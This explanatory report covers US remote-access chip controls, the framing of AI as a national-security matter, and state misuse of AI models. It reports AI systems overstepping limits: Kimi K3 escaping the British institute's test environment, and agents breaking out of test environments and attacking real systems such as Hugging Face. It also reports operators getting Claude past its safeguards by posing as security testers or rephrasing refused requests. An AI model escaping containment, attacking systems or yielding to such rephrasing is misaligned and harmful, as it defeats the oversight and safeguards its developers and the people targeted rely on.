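The controls covered the export of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia processor could still rent one abroad and send its work over the internet. An early example was the speech-recognition company iFlyTek, which rented access to restricted Nvidia chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

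BIS had long advised companies that selling computing capacity was a service rather than an export. The 2023 rule forbade shipments to third countries "for an entity" based in China but did not mention renting. Chip imports into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose sharply as companies there built data centres to serve Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). After Washington dropped Biden's rule, some Chinese firms may also have bought chips through subsidiaries in such countries. In May 2026 BIS told exporters that those purchases had needed a licence since 2023 (Quartz, 2026).

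The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, deals directly with the renting of computing power. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre known to give more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

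BIS expresses the limit in "total processing performance", or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed at basic arithmetic by the length of the numbers it handles. The H100's rating is 15,832, so the limit of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s. Horinger has more than 100 times that capacity. Officials add up the capacity of linked data centres so that nobody can split a training run across several buildings to stay under the limit.

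A chip seller must now check a data centre's customers as well as the data centre itself. If the operator will not say who its customers are and who owns them, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation. BIS also requires licences for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling, but exempts American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

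The National Law Review notes that the rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have not been exported.

The legal basis for BIS's restriction on remote access is also open to challenge. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote use. The bill passed the House but not the Senate, so BIS is now asserting much the same power without a new law, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule already banned supplying a data centre whose main remote user is a Chinese company, and it urges firms that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

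The American government was divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former senior trade official, called the bureau's distancing from the rule unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had said that several departments spent months pressing for sanctions on Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump said that Lutnick may have delayed the decision to avoid a clash with Beijing.

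### Do the controls work?

Moonshot provides the best evidence that losing remote access hurts. The company rents its compute, preferably from foreign providers. An anonymous source with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses overseas access entirely, and that capacity inside China could not make up the difference. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027, according to The Business Times. Moonshot has also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and begun looking for capacity in Europe. The forecast relies on that one source and assumes a complete cut-off, whereas BIS will consider licences case by case.

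One source said the rule might also push Zhipu's overdue GLM-5.5 into 2027, although outsiders cannot easily separate the rule's effect from that of the defences against distillation. The rule cannot explain why Chinese models fell behind on some rankings in November, because their developers had trained them before it took effect.

A narrow gap in 2026 shows that leaky controls did not keep China far behind, but it does not show what tight ones would do. Critics point to the quality of Chinese models after four years of controls. Lea told clients that DeepSeek's gains, which he credits partly to its skill in adapting models to domestic hardware, call the usefulness of the restrictions into question. But during those years Chinese laboratories could still rent foreign chips, use ones they had bought before the bans, and get smuggled ones. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*,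 trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia alone, nearly half of Epoch AI's estimate of what the whole Horinger site cost. The money spent on smuggling and renting suggests that Chinese companies did not consider domestic chips an adequate substitute.

Huawei is the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash. Training a model is harder than answering users' questions, however, and SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei's chips had earlier delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented.

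Huawei also cannot make enough chips, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

### The case for the controls and the case against

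BIS defends the new rule by arguing that a hostile state could use large amounts of compute to develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. The Council on Foreign Relations says China's chip shortage will worsen because demand is rising faster than Huawei can expand. Amodei of Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, wants the American lead kept as large as possible so that companies have room to slow down.

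The security argument is stronger for training new models than for using existing ones. A model with three trillion parameters, at one byte each, fits in the memory of about 40 H100s. A customer could therefore stay under the limit of roughly 758 H100s and still run more than a dozen copies, enough for a good deal of hacking.

Some opposition comes from American supporters of free markets. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, accepts that limits on remote access would probably slow foreign adversaries but warns that the limits would probably hold back innovation in the United States too. Lost sales in China also leave companies like Nvidia with less money for research.

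The most serious objection to the controls is that they strengthen the Chinese chipmakers they are meant to hold back. Chinese companies used to prefer Nvidia, so Huawei had few customers willing to put up with its chips' faults. Because of the controls, it now has those customers. In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*). He had an obvious reason to say so, and Epoch AI's figures contradict him on quantity. But the objection is about the longer term. According to VOA, Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap in models to widen at first while China's industry gradually becomes harder to cut off. If he is right, the controls give Washington more of a lead in the next few years but less influence afterwards.

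The value of chip export controls depends partly on how soon very powerful AI arrives. If it arrives by 2028, a few years of Chinese chip shortages could be decisive, but if the competition lasts for decades, a self-sufficient Huawei is the greater concern. Beijing wants its own chip industry regardless of American policy, so relaxing the controls would slow that effort but probably not end it.

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Chan's test is how well a model trained entirely on Chinese chips performs.

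## How did AI become a national-security matter, and who disputes it?

Governments now use several unusual powers over AI in the name of national security, including chip export controls. In 2016 most governments left AI to their science and industry ministries. Since then, politicians, officials and company executives have persuaded much of Washington and Beijing that national survival may depend on AI. Critics dispute their motives and doubt that the resulting policies make anyone safer.

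### How an issue becomes a security issue

Scholars of international relations call this process securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the best-known account of it in 1998. Someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, usually the state. If the audience agrees, the speaker can take measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy, emergency powers or a ban on trade.

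Securitisation theory is about persuasion, so it covers real threats as well as imagined ones. Terrorism is a real danger, but governments fight it with powers they would not use against traffic accidents, which kill far more people. So saying that politicians have securitised AI doesn't mean they are wrong about it.

An audience can also reject a security claim. American officials have told Europeans that relying on Chinese AI hardware endangers their security. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) treats this warning as an attempt at securitisation that may fail, because European firms with good experience of Chinese suppliers have little reason to accept it.

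### From Beijing's 2017 plan to "Winning the Race"

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Its drafters justified the plan by writing that the major developed countries already treated AI as a way to strengthen their economies and protect national security. Americans soon cited the Chinese plan in the same way. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, dates the American fear of losing a race to 2017.

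In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was underprepared. It called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and build closer ties with AI companies, and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among the people behind the chip controls of October 2022, according to WIRED reporting cited by Transformer.

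President Biden signed the first national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024. He told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster, and he made foreign spying on American AI companies a top intelligence priority. Safety was also a large part of the policy. Biden made the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute the companies' main contact for testing models, and an accompanying framework barred agencies from taking humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

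President Trump kept the security argument but dropped much of the safety argument. In January 2025 he revoked Biden's main AI order and issued his own, which set a policy to "sustain and enhance America’s global AI dominance" (excerpted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). The new order commissioned the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*. *Winning the Race* argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. It recommends removing regulations, building data centres faster and selling American AI to allies.

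Later orders use the same language for different purposes. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI and government laboratories' data, because America was "in a race for global technology dominance", according to the text in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He likened its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. A month later he treated state regulation of AI as a security matter too. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order against state AI laws, opens by linking American leadership in AI to "national and economic security and dominance".

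### "Safety" becomes "security"

Britain opened the world's first government AI safety institute in November 2023, after hosting an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI at Bletchley Park. The United States soon opened its own. Both institutes tested models before release, with the companies' consent, for abilities such as helping to make weapons or break into computers.

On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard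 Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, then assigned the centre to check commercial AI against national-security standards.

The institutes' names changed more than their work did. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the isolated environment in which the British institute was testing it, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A central worry of the institutes' founders was that models could escape their testers, and the British institute still studies that risk under its new name. However, its stated remit no longer covers whether AI treats job applicants fairly.

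### The orders, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By 2026 AI models' hacking ability had made the White House more interested in testing. On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which hacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

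Over the summer, AI agents from several American companies broke out of their test environments and attacked real systems, which increased the pressure on the administration. On 29 September Trump hosted a large group of technology executives, and the heads or senior leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, each promised four layers of checks:

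- controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to make sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Amodei signed for Anthropic four days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. The administration thus trusted Anthropic to police itself while considering it too risky for military systems.

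The signatories have since accepted deadlines of 31 December 2026 for setting up the internal team and hiring the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for the controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Also on 29 September, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally reserve the first term for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but the order also applies it to ordinary AI such as customer-service chatbots. In a poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred the new term.

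On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, runs it. His deputies are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027.

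Trump told the Force to consult consumers, religious organisations and companies as well as operators of critical infrastructure, so it is not purely a security body. But he put the head of the intelligence agencies, Jay Clayton, in charge rather than a science adviser or the commerce secretary. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*).

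### China's version

China's leaders also describe AI as a contest among states. At a Politburo study session in 2018, Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he urged them to master advanced chips and basic software and warned of unprecedented risks, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) by Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University. Abiri also quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, who in 2023 accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony.

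Chinese officials use the word *anquan* for both safety and security, so the old and new names of the British institute would usually be the same in Chinese. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped which terms appear close together in official AI documents from 2023 to 2025. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was the best-connected term and was most closely linked to "stability". "Safety" was linked to "robustness" and "reliability" in the American texts, and to "health" in the European ones. Chinese officials therefore seem to have social order in mind when they discuss AI safety, while American officials in those years were thinking about whether a system worked properly. But the American documents included the Biden order that Trump revoked, so the study probably misses much of Washington's recent turn to security language.

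Beijing has used security both to restrain its companies and to help them. In 2023 Chinese firms held back chatbots for months until the internet regulator finished its rules on generative AI. The final rules kept the draft's censorship requirements and security assessments but dropped its blanket licensing scheme. Scholars whom Abiri cites think officials relaxed the rules partly to help Chinese companies compete. Abiri acknowledges that this evidence is more circumstantial than the American evidence, because outsiders have to infer Chinese officials' motives from speeches and successive drafts.

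Chinese regulators also take seriously the risk of AI escaping human control. An official framework from September 2024 warned that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with people for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Rules issued in May 2026 require developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents.

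In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for companies to moderate the development of frontier AI. Beijing responded with criticism, although its own regulators feared similar dangers. Global Times called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War playbook" for curbing Chinese AI, and China Daily called the three men's remarks a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. China Daily added that an AI safety framework that excluded China was "not quite global". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering" and "vicious competition".

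Some of this is propaganda, but the suspicion has a basis. American officials had said openly for three years that they wanted China to stay behind, and Amodei supports limits on chip sales to China while calling for restraint in AI development. Beijing can easily see both proposals as part of the same effort to keep China behind.

### The case for treating AI as a security matter

The strongest argument for treating AI as a national-security matter starts with the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. A government that obtained agents with the same skills could direct them at an enemy's hospitals or banks. The Chinese minister who warned about American models and the American officials who set up classified hacking tests disagree about much else, but they agree that these abilities are dangerous.

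Rival states already hack one another's networks, and companies cannot stop them alone. Even Anthropic does not expect to keep out the best state hackers, and a company can't arrest spies, intercept a foreign agency's messages or threaten retaliation. Some safety tests also require classified information. A private evaluator without a security clearance can't easily tell whether a model's advice on designing a nuclear warhead is correct. People who dislike talk of an AI race can still accept these reasons for government involvement.

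Many advocates also argue that their own country must develop advanced AI first. In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, and that pausing would hand power to adversaries. In a 2024 essay he proposed an alliance of democracies that would develop AI quickly, restrict rivals' access to chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they adopted democratic government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that year that "the free world's very survival is at stake".

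This further claim needs its own evidence. Dangerous models, hostile rivals and vulnerable companies are good reasons to guard weights, test models and repair software. They justify hurrying only if a lead lasts long enough to protect its holder and hurrying does not create more danger than the lead removes. The belief that a lead would last depends on the arguments for a decisive strategic advantage, which events have not yet confirmed.

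### The case against the race story

In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if no race exists. They argued that such talk makes governments more suspicious, discourages them from discussing safety with one another, and can start a race. If a race does begin, they wrote, developers may neglect safety to move faster, and the winner may gain more power than anyone should hold.

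Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh relied on reasoning and historical analogy, since there was little AI competition to study in 2018. In a well-known Cold War example, American politicians warned in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the "missile gap" favoured the Americans. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would have predicted the Chinese reaction of September 2026, although Chinese state newspapers might have attacked an American proposal in any case.

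Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the study on which Transformer based its article. The study examines how companies promoted the idea by comparing speeches, advertisements, testimony and policy papers with what the speakers wanted. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a Facebook data scandal, he said that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sells to the Pentagon, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement just after Trump's 2025 inauguration that read "America Must Win the AI War." Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called the tactic an "open secret": "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

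These cases show that people who warned about China often stood to gain from the policies they proposed. They don't show that the warnings were false or that companies caused the policy. The article accepts that some of the people giving the warnings were sincere. Military planners had their own reasons to worry after 2017, and the chip controls that Biden officials designed cost Nvidia a great deal of money.

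The companies used national security to argue for different policies, so a government cannot choose among them on that basis alone. Anthropic cited the threat from China to argue for tighter chip controls. OpenAI warned the White House in March 2025 that state AI laws could "undermine" national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules for frontier models.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri takes the competition as given and asks whether relaxing the rules would help a country win it. He thinks the case for relaxing them depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows companies down a great deal, and that the lead brings more security than the missing safeguards would have. Against the first, he points out that the benchmark gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a rival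 catches up that quickly, a country has given up its safeguards for a brief advantage, and the rival ends up with the same dangerous abilities.

A small gap in scores can hide a longer lag, but even a lead of several months would give a country little lasting protection, which supports his main point.

His argument about the cost of regulation rests largely on an analogy with environmental rules. He cites research that found these rules had small effects on competitiveness, and he credits them with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. But carmakers have years to adapt to an emissions standard, whereas Anthropic had to delay training its next model when it put security first in 2026. Safety rules can be worth such a delay, but it is hard to argue that they never slow developers down.

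Another objection concerns how much risk the public accepts. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies largely set their own limits on how often a system may fail dangerously, whereas engineers of nuclear plants and weapons have long had to meet agreed ones. On this view, fear of falling behind leads the military to accept tools that would fail its ordinary tests. Maven's poor record at identifying objects makes the concern reasonable, although analysts were supposed to check its results.

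### What the framing changes

According to the theory, leaders who call an issue a matter of survival usually want more power over it. But American leaders have mostly used the AI threat to justify fewer rules for domestic companies and more for foreigners. The Trump administration threatened to use emergency law against Anthropic but has not required any company to get permission before releasing a model. Appeals to security have not stopped regulation, though. California and Illinois have passed laws on audits of AI developers, according to Crowell & Moring, and Congress is considering a bill with similar requirements.

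Secrecy has increased more clearly. Because the NSA's hacking tests are classified, outsiders can't check whether the threshold for a covered model is sensible or whether a company has met it. There is a good reason to classify the tests, since publishing them would show hostile hackers which skills to look for in a model. The arrangement also gives the NSA, which uses undisclosed software flaws for spying, an early look at the best tools for finding them.

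The effect on public budgets has been small compared with private spending. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which is still a tiny fraction of what American technology firms invest each year. The companies gain much more from a government that lets them build quickly and treats their success as the nation's than from what it pays them.

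Treating AI as a national-security matter has also moved decisions towards defence and intelligence officials. Under the June order, the NSA's director sets the threshold, while the drafters must consult the Commerce Department, which houses the renamed institute, among other bodies. The Washington Post reported that intelligence agencies had sought a larger role in evaluating models, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force. Its targets include misuse of AI by foreign states and the criminals they sponsor, and it also advises on how to avoid "burdensome regulation" (Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

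Congress has had little part in this. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a lasting strategy with congressional authorisation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force may yet recommend firmer rules, as its reported charter includes considering whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards. For now, laboratories mostly choose what to disclose, and after the breakouts of 2026 some waited weeks or months to disclose them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

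## What have hostile states done with AI so far?

States that already spied on one another are using AI to spy faster and on more targets. No documented case comes close to catastrophic misuse. Most of the evidence comes from reports that AI companies publish about misuse of their models. The cases involve state-linked groups, meaning hackers or operatives whom investigators tie to a government, with much more confidence in some cases than in others.

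### The campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a version of its model that writes and runs software. After a ten-day investigation, the company concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

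People chose the targets and decided when to break in and which data to take. Claude mapped each target's network, looked for weak points, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, measured by effort. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw and get in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

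Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks* reports that most of the attempts failed but as many as four succeeded, and that in some of those the hackers stole sensitive information. Anthropic said the hackers had not breached the US government but would not say whether they had tried. Anthropic also saw signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations.

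Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The operators also had to deceive Claude, so they claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

Outsiders have questioned how much Anthropic can prove. The company said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese government was behind the campaign, citing the digital infrastructure the hackers used and other clues, but it did not publish the evidence or name any victims. When Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, independent agencies had not confirmed the attribution. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the claim "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of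 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had discovered the attack and identified the group.

As of February 2026, Google had still not seen a state group use its Gemini model to automate most of an attack, CyberScoop reported. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, suggested that state spies may be holding back because they want to stay hidden, and an AI agent that tries thousands of things quickly is easy to detect. He expected AI to help small criminal gangs more than governments.

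### Russian spies and Ukraine's drones

In September 2026, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking group that used AI agents built on Claude partly to hide its malicious software. The agents tested the software against security products and, if any detected it, rewrote and retested it until none did. Defenders used to slow attackers down by identifying their tools, which forced the attackers to build new ones. Anthropic warned that a capable group might now replace its tools faster than defenders can identify them.

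Anthropic tracked the group's misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. In that time, the group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It was particularly interested in drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built and learned about a product the maker had not yet announced.

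It also took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and targeted the WhatsApp messages of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It broke into three hotel Wi-Fi providers to reach people while they travelled. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa, which had no obvious connection with the war.

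People set the targets and adjusted the automated routines when needed. Claude handled much of the rest, from researching victims to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

Anthropic wrote only that its findings were "consistent with" public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom the American and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft had reported on the same hotel attacks in the summer. According to The Insider, it linked them to Midnight Blizzard and concluded that AI had done a significant part of the work. This case is better supported than the 2025 Chinese case because two companies with different vantage points on the same hackers reached similar conclusions.

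The SVR was already dangerous before AI agents of this kind existed. American officials blame it for the SolarWinds break-in, discovered in 2020, which reached several US government departments. In 2026 the SVR, or a group much like it, used Claude to pursue more victims at once.

### A harder case in Changsha

Anthropic's September report also describes Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who targeted roughly 50 organisations. They used Claude to search security products for unreported flaws, and one automated routine found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Other agents ran unattended around the clock, collecting American military documents and public statements. The group also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

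Anthropic calls this espionage, but it did not tie the group to any Chinese agency. Two of the operators were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group also attacked more than a dozen Chinese companies, which would be odd for a state spy service. Its members may have been contractors, or ambitious students collecting tools and data that they hoped to sell.

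### Artex and the American agencies

Groups that want an automated hacking system can now download one of several for free. Developers usually present these systems as tools for testing one's own defences. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in September Google described two Chinese spy groups experimenting with automated systems, one of which had used Gemini to try to design its own. At that point Google had not seen anyone run an attack autonomously from start to finish.

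Two months later Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported finding the first system that compared software before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update fixed, wrote an attack and launched it without human help. Google did not attribute the system to a state. The operator's notes were in Russian and the apparent targets were French media, entertainment and education websites, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

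Google's findings about governments were more modest. Suspected Chinese spy groups were testing ready-made attack systems, and one group was building its own. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that one such system, Cairn, was used against the American aerospace sector, but does not name a government behind the attack. Google's analysts wrote that these tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that help defenders catch them. Hultquist said attackers were mostly going after known, unfixed weaknesses "with much greater speed and scale", according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

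The most widely used of these systems is Artex, which a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026 to help organisations defend themselves, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. On 4 December the New York Times reported that suspected Chinese hackers had used Artex to breach several American government agencies, including networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) notes that the newspaper cited US officials. Reuters could not verify the account, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

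The breached CIA system was unclassified and used to analyse publicly available information, and no classified material was involved, a US official told the Associated Press. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* treats that breach as separate from those of the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database for police forces, in which Artex was reportedly used. Investigators have not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive.

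The use of Artex does not identify the hackers, because anyone can download it. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. The FBI warned on 13 November that "a variety of malicious cyber actors" were using it, including people with little technical skill, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). In that warning, the FBI did not mention the agency breaches or blame China for them. Microsoft has reported that a group aligned with China used Artex against hundreds of organisations, but that does not show that it broke into the American agencies.

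If the officials are right, the case shows how AI changes espionage. Artex tries to exploit known flaws that victims have not yet fixed, and it can attack many targets in quick succession. The New York Times noted that Chinese intelligence services have spent 15 years trying to get into sensitive American networks, but officials and specialists thought it unusual to see so many intrusions at once.

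### North Korean applicants and recruiters

North Korea mainly uses hacking and fraud to earn money. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get remote jobs at American technology companies. Claude helped them invent convincing work histories, pass coding tests and do the work once hired. A company could be paying a salary to a sanctioned government without knowing it. AI is particularly useful for this kind of fraud because it hides poor English and weak programming skills, which might otherwise give an applicant away.

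In November 2026, Google described a suspected North Korean group that posed as recruiters. The group targeted cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe with fake profiles that used AI-generated pictures, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*. Victims who accepted an invitation to a fake online meeting could give the group access to their computers. The hackers then changed the settings of the companies' own AI coding assistant so that starting it installed a back door.

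Google has not said how much money this group took. It is also unclear how much AI helped, because North Korean hackers were already stealing cryptocurrency on a large scale before they started using AI-generated profile pictures.

### Influence and surveillance

Anthropic's September report covers nine influence operations, in which people secretly tried to manipulate public opinion, and several cases of surveillance. Not all of them involved governments. The table gives examples that did or probably did.

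| Country behind it | What operatives used Claude for | How sure Anthropic was | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Pro-Russian news for a radio station in the Central African Republic | Called it a covert operation directed by the Russian state | Daily broadcasts, which local news outlets picked up |
| Iran | Propaganda plans, invented personas and content in several languages | Named three state-aligned institutions | Channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards spread some of it |
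| United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-written testimony for the UN | High confidence of a link to government officials | No confirmed effect on policy or wide public attention |
| China | Profiling Uyghurs in Syria and trying to recruit informants among their contacts | Low confidence that a contractor did it for state security | Outreach took place, but its success is unknown |
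| China | Daily briefings on dissidents and a list of ten citizens to "control" | Linked the accounts to local police and security bodies | One bureau turned its routine into a manual for staff |
| Iran | Tools to unmask and profile social media users | High confidence of a link to domestic security bodies | One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year |
| Mali | A system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | Thought the user was probably a consultant to state intelligence | The system is running, and banning the user did not stop it |

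American officials do not usually name the United Arab Emirates or Mali as adversaries, and the Emirates is an American partner. In several of these cases, the people most at risk are a government's own citizens and exiles, for whom that government may be far more dangerous than any foreign one.

AI let these governments do this work with far fewer staff. In the Syrian case, an operator who spoke no Arabic sent messages in the local dialect and had Claude translate the replies as they arrived. In another Chinese case, one office used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month into religious figures, work that had previously taken many teams of analysts.

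AI made the propaganda cheaper to produce, but most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine response. Established state media reached the widest audiences, including the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik, whose staff used Claude as an extra editor. However, Anthropic caught some of the operations early, and it usually cannot see what happens to a text after the user copies it elsewhere.

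Claude's safeguards worked inconsistently. Claude refused to help the Russian operator in the Central African Republic who wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. It also refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a Chinese user, but produced guidance naming the ten citizens after the user rephrased the request. The Malian consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from a feature that writes an intelligence file on any phone number.

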